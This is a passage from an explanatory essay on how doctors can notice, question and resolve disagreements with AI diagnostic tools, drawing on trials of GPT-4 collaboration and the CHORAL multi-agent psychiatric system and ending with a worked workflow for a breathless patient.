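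A doctor who rejects advice because of a red light may have no reason of her own to reject it. She has deferred to three other models, which helps the patient only if they are right. These models may also detect planted errors better than they detect the errors language models tend to make, particularly as GPT-5.1 helped to rate ChatGPT-5.1's advice. In a hospital, the most dangerous case would be a green light on a mistake that all three models share.

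Averaging also hides disagreement between models. Ratings of 80%, 80% and 80% produce the same light as 100%, 100% and 40%, although the models differ sharply only in the second set.

Nudges have a fairly good record in ordinary hospital software. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a 2023 review, found reported improvements in care for 19 of 24 nudges. Many of these changed a default or made information easier to see, for example when doctors ordered drugs or laboratory tests. Getting a doctor to judge a diagnosis more critically is harder.

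Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI is confident. This would be easy to implement, though it is untested, and it would not help when the AI is confident but wrong. With a 75% threshold, the breathless woman's doctor would still see persuasive reasons to diagnose pneumonia.

### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 that software should show evidence for and against several possibilities instead of justifying only one. For the breathless woman, the screen could list a raised white cell count as evidence for pneumonia, and a normal temperature and weeks of symptoms as evidence against it. It could list sleeping propped up as evidence for heart failure, and low oxygen under both diagnoses because either can cause it.

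That last entry corrects a misleading impression left by the feature attribution, where low oxygen added 25 points to the chance of pneumonia. SHAP compares a patient with the average patient, and low oxygen does make pneumonia more likely by that comparison. But it may not help the doctor distinguish pneumonia from heart failure, which is the choice the doctor has to make.

Listing several diagnoses isn't enough by itself. The radiologists in Spitzer's trial saw five, each with a justification, and still followed the top one in most cases where it was wrong. Arguments against each diagnosis might have helped, but they would have given the radiologists more to read. They also can't help with a diagnosis that the software leaves out.

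### Comparing the AI's reasoning with the doctor's

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) included arguments on both sides as part of a larger design. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, and produce a table of where the two agreed and differed, with brief criticisms of each diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss any of it with the system.

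Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to complete as many as they could of six written cases. Twenty-seven saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could then revise their answers. The table gives average scores for diagnostic reasoning.

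| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

Both gains over ordinary resources were statistically significant, but the differences among the last three rows were not. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who then used the AI, so their gain to 82% includes any benefit of a second look. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

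Goh and colleagues had used the same written cases in an earlier trial of ordinary GPT-4, which found no significant gain. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement in their trial to its collaborative design. The design may have contributed, but their participants also had to enter every case into the system, and only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. No group used GPT-4 in the same way without the comparison table, so the table's effect is unknown.

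On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw GPT-4's answers first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (interval 1 to 16). If the aim is a higher average score, this is evidence against having doctors record their own judgement first. But GPT-4 was usually right on these cases, so moving towards its answers would have helped. The researchers didn't add errors to its answers or report how often doctors rejected its wrong diagnoses.

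When doctors answered first, their answers also influenced the AI's. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the list it was meant to produce independently included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A table built from such a list will understate how much the doctor and the AI would have disagreed working independently. Software could avoid this by giving the AI only the case and hiding the result until the doctor has answered.

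The system also left out the comparison in 10% of the cases where doctors answered first. One exchange did show how a doctor can contest a written reason. GPT-4 had written that a patient had a fever, and a physician pointed out that the case described none. GPT-4 then corrected this, writing that 99.6°F didn't count as a fever. The physician could object because the case included the temperature.

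### Showing where several AI appraisals differ

A system can also produce several assessments and show where they differ. *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does this for psychiatric follow-up, using phone data and questionnaires to estimate patients' condition two weeks ahead. Four AI agents separately examine the same data, one each for depression, anxiety, stress and sleep. Another agent combines their assessments, and the four then check whether the summary represents those assessments accurately. Clinicians can open a record of the disagreements and revisions.

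Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians reviewed four cases each, two with CHORAL and two with a single agent given the same patient data. They rated each system from 1 to 7 on how well it supported their work.

| What clinicians rated | Single agent | CHORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying alternative interpretations | 4.25 | 5.41 |
| Finding grounds to challenge the output | 4.45 | 5.07 |
| Knowing what to rely on and what to verify | 4.61 | 5.11 |
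| Prioritising concerns | 4.95 | 5.02 |
| Amount and organisation of information | 4.70 | 4.50 |

Only the first three of the five differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The ratings are opinions about the software, and Koh and colleagues didn't measure whether clinicians rejected more of its wrong predictions. The highest rating is unsurprising, since CHORAL displayed alternative interpretations and the single agent didn't.

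Many of CHORAL's warnings were open to challenge. In a separate test on data from 74 college students, the system was about as accurate overall as assuming that nobody's condition would change. It predicted 118 of 295 deteriorations, all of which that assumption would miss, but only 29% of its warnings were correct. Removing the agent that writes the summary raised the share of deteriorations caught from 40% to 46% but also increased false alarms. Combining the appraisals evidently removed some correct warnings along with the mistaken ones.

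One clinician said a disagreement between agents gave them a reason to "ask the patient something more specific". CHORAL encourages this by separating questions that the records can answer from those that only the patient or another source can answer. A similar system might prompt the breathless woman's doctor to ask how she sleeps. Clinicians found CHORAL's suggested questions useful as reminders but rather generic, and some doubted they would read the full deliberation during a visit. They preferred to see only where the agents disagreed, what had changed and what remained unresolved.

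### Deferring, overruling or asking someone else

Once a disagreement is visible, someone has to decide how to respond. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) distinguishes three responses in the literature and tests them on an invented case. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker would rather give no drugs and monitor the patient closely, partly because the patient fears another bleed.

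Some philosophers think Dr Parker should defer to the system because its training on so many cases probably makes it more likely to be right. Pozzi and colleagues reply that accuracy claims for medical AI are often inflated, and that choosing a treatment depends on more than accuracy. Although the system has compared the patient with thousands of similar ones, Dr Parker has seen this patient and heard about the fear of bleeding.

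Laws and guidelines, such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, tend to stress that a doctor can overrule an AI system. Pozzi and colleagues object that these rules rarely specify when she should, so a doctor who dislikes software could discard good advice. They mention a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England, in which staff overrode a computerised safety system and five people were seriously hurt. They acknowledge that researchers have documented little comparable harm from overruling medical AI.

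Kempt and Nagel's rule of calling in a second doctor takes time the patient may not have, and that doctor might recommend yet another treatment.

Pozzi and colleagues propose asking what a disagreement is about before trying to resolve it. The doctor and the system may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or reflect different values. Depending on the answer, the doctor might repeat a test, look for more evidence, adjust the treatment or refer the patient. The researchers oppose a standard protocol for all disagreements and think some needn't be resolved. In their example, Dr Parker might consider the system's recommendation without adopting it and settle on a short course of blood thinners.

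This is a better description of good practice than the other three, but it gives a hurried doctor less guidance. A compromise can also be a sign of anchoring. In the earlier example, the doctor who rejected an extreme dose of fluid still nearly doubled her own dose. Dr Parker's short course would look the same in the records whether it reflected a reassessment of the clot or just the influence of the AI's recommendation, so a stated reason would help to distinguish the two. Some disagreements also have no midpoint, such as the one between pneumonia and heart failure, so the breathless woman's doctor needs a test that can tell them apart.

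### Time, liability and the burden of giving reasons

In Everett's trial, doctors who answered before seeing the AI took 57 seconds longer per case on average than those who saw it first, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six participants who hadn't followed the instructions raised the difference to 92 seconds, which was statistically significant. An extra 92 seconds for each of 20 patients would add about half an hour to a shift. A hospital might reserve the procedure for decisions that can safely wait a few minutes and where a mistake would be serious.

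A doctor who fears blame may also find that following the hospital's approved software is easier to defend than overruling it. How a court would treat either choice depends on the country and the facts. A written reason for her choice shows that she considered the output, though a patient's lawyer could use a poor reason against her.

How easily a doctor can disagree with an AI depends largely on which decisions she has to justify. Pozzi and colleagues criticise Bjerring and Busch for treating the AI as the default, so that a doctor who relies on her clinical experience has to justify doing so. Hospital software can create the same default even if nobody argues for it. Agreeing is always quicker if a doctor can accept an output with one click but must type a paragraph to reject it.

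The hospital could ask doctors for a one-sentence reason whether they accept or reject the AI's output. "Accepted because the X-ray and blood tests fit" takes no longer to write than "rejected because the history suggests heart failure". It could also have a second doctor review agreements, using a random sample to limit the work, which might uncover some false confirmations. Neither guarantees careful thought, since people soon learn to paste in a stock phrase.

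### A workflow for the breathless woman

The table combines several of these ideas into one consultation and marks how much evidence there is for each step.

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Her account | A nurse writes down in her words that she wakes breathless and sleeps propped up. She checks the entry before any output appears. | Untested as a protection against AI influence |
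| First judgement | The doctor records "probably heart failure". | Tested; may reduce deference, with no clear gain in accuracy |
| Output and inputs | The screen shows "pneumonia, 80%" and states that the classifier used one X-ray and did not receive her account. | Untested with patients' accounts; a similar statement didn't stop GPs double-counting a test |
| Comparison | The screen lists findings for and against both diagnoses. | Tested only as part of a larger system |
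| Her objection | The doctor tells her about the disagreement, and she can ask for a review. | Untested |
| Resolution | The doctor orders a blood test for heart strain and waits for the result before settling the diagnosis. | Ordinary medical practice, but untested as a response to AI disagreement |
| Reason | The doctor writes one sentence explaining the decision, whether or not it matches the output. | Clinicians have given such reasons in research; effect on decisions untested |

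With the earlier invented figures, the classifier's score and the woman's account together make the odds 2:1 in favour of heart failure. If a raised result on the blood test is five times as likely with heart failure as with pneumonia, getting one would change the odds to 10:1, a 91% chance of heart failure, and she would get the right drugs.

If a normal result were ten times as likely with pneumonia as with heart failure, it would lower the odds of heart failure to 2:10, a 17% chance. The doctor would then have good reason to treat pneumonia after all. The woman's objection would have led to a useful test without changing the diagnosis, as should sometimes happen under a fair procedure.

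Her right to object requires a review procedure as well as a button. If she asks for a review by someone who hasn't seen the score, as Ploug and Holm's proposal would allow, the reviewer should read her account as well as the X-ray, and would need the authority to order tests and change the prescription. The review could delay sending her home, but it shouldn't delay oxygen or other urgent treatment. If she became very ill, the doctor might have to treat both conditions before the result came back.

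She also has to know there is something to object to. If she hears only "you have pneumonia," she has no reason to mention the pillows again. The doctor could say, "The software suggests pneumonia from your X-ray, but it didn't have what you told me about your nights, which makes me think of your heart." She could then add that her ankles have been swelling, information that neither the doctor nor the classifier had.
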